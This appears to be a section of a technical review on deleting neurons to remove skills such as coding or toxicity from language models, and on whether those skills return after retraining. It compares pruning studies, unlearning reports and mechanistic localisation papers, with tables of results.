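In Pochinkov's early experiments, performance on the targeted skill sometimes rose again after several rounds of deleting neurons, rather than declining steadily as one would expect. In each round, he removed the feed-forward neurons with the highest ratios of activity on code to activity on general text, and noted the lowest ratio among them. This threshold usually fell from round to round as the most specialised neurons disappeared, but at some points it rose sharply. Many of the surviving neurons had evidently become much more active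 on code relative to general text.

Backup mechanisms becoming active could cause such a jump. Damage could too, because removing neurons from earlier layers gives neurons in later layers unfamiliar inputs. Recording which neurons changed, and whether deleting them lowers accuracy on code, would help distinguish the two causes.

Pochinkov's tentative explanation is that some feed-forward neurons promote a concept in the model's output and others demote it. Suppose a code token has a score of 2, made up of 1 from the rest of the network, 4 from promoting neurons and −3 from demoting ones. All these neurons are active mainly on code, so an activation ratio marks all of them for deletion. Deleting the promoting neurons first lowers the score to −2. Deleting the demoting neurons then raises it to 1, and the model recovers some ability to predict code. No statistic based on the size of activations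 can prevent this, because size doesn't show whether a neuron promotes or demotes the concept.

A half-deleted mechanism may also send misleading signals to later layers. If so, removing the remaining half would help, just as a better replacement value eliminates Li and Janson's "spoofing" errors.

The clearest published case of a removed skill returning is the late rise in OPT-1.3B's accuracy on code under single cuts, but this may be partly an artefact of measurement. Pochinkov and Schoots used top-ten accuracy and included the most common tokens. If ten tokens made up 40 per cent of the code, a model that listed those ten every time would score 40 per cent. A heavily pruned model could therefore gain accuracy just by predicting spaces, brackets and line breaks. The stricter measure, which skips the 50 most common tokens, would show whether any real ability had returned.

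Mean toxicity also rebounded in OPT-1.3B when pruning continued well after toxic outputs had become rare, but the share of outputs above the toxicity threshold stayed low. The mean can rise without any output crossing the threshold. If 1,000 outputs each score 0.15, the mean is 0.15, but none counts as toxic under a threshold of 0.8. Pochinkov and Schoots attribute the rise in Llama 2 to garbled text, which the classifier rated as somewhat more toxic than ordinary sentences. The same may be true of OPT. If so, the rebound comes from how the classifier scores nonsense, and the model has not regained a tendency to insult people.

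### Can the skill come back with training?

Pochinkov and Schoots conjecture that pruning is more likely to eradicate a behaviour than other methods of control, which may only hide it. They contrast pruning with training from human feedback, after which users can still extract suppressed knowledge with adversarial prompts. They did not test the conjecture with the anamnesis index, which is based on how much retraining a model needs to regain its original performance on the forget set.

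Part of the conjecture follows from the way they delete neurons. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a feed-forward block's output. The gradients for one neuron's weights are

∂L/∂w_out = z · δ and ∂L/∂w_in = (δ · w_out) · σ′(w_in · x + b) · x

Deleting a neuron sets z and w_out to zero, so the gradients for its input weights, output weights and bias are zero on every input. Ordinary training therefore leaves the neuron dead. The skill can return only through the surviving neurons, and how easily it returns depends on how much of it they retain.

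Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, retrained pruned versions of GPT-2 and two smaller models, DistilBERT (66 million parameters) and DistilGPT2 (82 million). They first trained each model for three epochs to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked neurons by the difference between their mean activation on location names and on other words, deleted the top-ranked half, and retrained the models on the same task.

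The table shows the F1 score for all kinds of names. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of marked names that are correct and recall R is the share of true names that the model finds.

| Stage | DistilBERT, location neurons | DistilGPT2, location neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
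| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its performance after pruning and regained nearly all of it after two epochs of retraining. DistilGPT2 ended up performing better than it had before pruning, perhaps because it had received eight more epochs of training than the original model.

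Lo and colleagues also traced where the concept went. In DistilBERT, 22 per cent of the neurons in the final layer at first responded strongly to location names, the largest share of any layer. After pruning and retraining, this share had dropped to 9 per cent, while the share in layer 4 had risen from 14 to 20 per cent. In GPT-2 the concept spread more evenly over the layers. The neurons that came to represent it had tended to respond to related words before. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded most to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". Two epochs later its top words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and by the eighth epoch "Bronze" had reappeared beside "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues caution that the link between old and new meanings is loose. If the link holds, a second attempt at removal would be harder, because the concept would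 now share neurons with other concepts that the model should keep.

The network's recovery after two epochs of retraining is good evidence that a pruned network can relearn a concept, but weak evidence that the concept remained in the network after pruning. The retraining data contained thousands of labelled place names, so the model could have learned the task afresh. Relearning was also not much faster than the original learning, which took three epochs. A better comparison would be with a network that had lost as many neurons but had never been trained on the task.

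The pruning was not selective either. In DistilBERT, F1 fell by 95 per cent for location names and by 96 per cent for all names. In DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons did more damage than deleting the supposed location neurons, which casts doubt on the neuron ranking in that model. Deleting half of a small network is also very different from removing 2 per cent of a larger one.

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* tested a method closer to selective pruning, ablating neurons that are active on the forget task and inactive on retain tasks. It was among the methods that failed to withstand fine-tuning. Ablating individual weights by importance worked much better, which the researchers attributed to its finer grain. The report is the most direct evidence against the conjecture of Pochinkov and Schoots, though it gives no figures for either method.

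The researchers explain the quick recovery with an example. When they trained a model to forget that the capital of France is Paris, it also forgot that the capital of Italy is Rome, about 75 per cent as strongly. Much of the apparent forgetting may therefore have come from damage to the model's handling of the word "capital". Training on any text about capitals could repair that damage and so restore the fact about Paris. Pruning could fail in the same way. If accuracy on code falls because the model has lost neurons that handle indentation and brackets, a little training on harmless code may restore those functions, along with the rest of the model's programming knowledge.

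Their remedy is to prevent collateral damage. "Disruption masking" changes a weight only if the gradients for forgetting and retaining have the same sign, so that an update does not serve one aim at the other's expense. They combine this with meta-learning, which repeatedly restores the hidden ability during unlearning so that the procedure can keep removing it. The combined method outperformed TAR, the best existing method they had tested, by 40 per cent. Both parts rely on gradients. The researchers found nothing that matched backpropagation for identifying which weights to target, which counts against criteria based on activations alone.

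### Locating the mechanism that holds a fact

A skill may also return easily because researchers removed the wrong stage of the computation. Suppose early layers look up a fact about a person mentioned in the prompt, and later layers turn it into an answer. Deleting neurons in the later layers stops the answer, but the fact is still in the network, so retraining only has to build a new route to the output. Deleting the lookup instead would leave no retrieved fact for retraining to connect to the output.

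*Mechanistic Unlearning*, presented at ICML 2025, tested this idea on facts about athletes and on CounterFact, a collection of factual statements. It compares two ways of locating a fact. The first is to find the components that a model needs in order to preserve its output. The second is to find a mechanism with predictable intermediate states, in this case the components that connect a subject to its attributes. The paper then trains only the chosen components so that the model gives different answers. Training the components found the second way made the change hold up better when the question or answer had a different format, made the original facts harder to relearn, and had fewer side effects.

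An earlier workshop version, *Robust Knowledge Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations*, reports that automated methods of finding the components led to smaller edits, but the resulting models were much less robust. The smaller edits coincided with shallow removal, although a small edit seems precise and pruning papers often treat a small number of deleted neurons as a sign of success.

Activation statistics don't distinguish between neurons that store something and neurons that pass it on, since both are active when the skill is in use. A researcher who wanted to prune the lookup stage would first have to identify it another way. The result also may not extend beyond facts. "Which sport does this athlete play?" has one answer and an identifiable step that supplies it, whereas coding draws on many kinds of knowledge and probably has no single lookup to remove. The two papers also change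 components by training them, so they don't show how a model would respond to deleting them.

### Recovery after compression

*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* reports strong recovery in newer models, but after a different kind of damage, the deletion of the neurons least selective for the task. The pruned mathematics and coding models were then fine-tuned for two epochs on about 7,000 examples using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small correction to the weight matrices. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by models that had lost about 35 per cent of their feed-forward neurons.

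| Model | Intact | After pruning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math 7B | 94.5 | 57.9 | 73.8 |
| Math 1.5B | 84.0 | 22.4 | 51.3 |
| Coder 7B | 85.4 | 43.3 | 68.3 |
| Coder 1.5B | 62.8 | 6.7 | 31.1 |

Fine-tuning also stopped much of the endless repetition. In the larger mathematics model, the share of responses that got stuck repeating text fell from 99.6 to 18.1 per cent.

These models had kept the neurons most specific to mathematics or code, so their recovery cannot count as the return of a removed skill. The paper reports no fine-tuning for the models that lost their most selective neurons and collapsed at about 10 per cent pruning. Fine-tuning those models for the same two epochs, along with models that had the same number of neurons deleted at random, would show whether losing the task's own neurons makes a skill harder to relearn.
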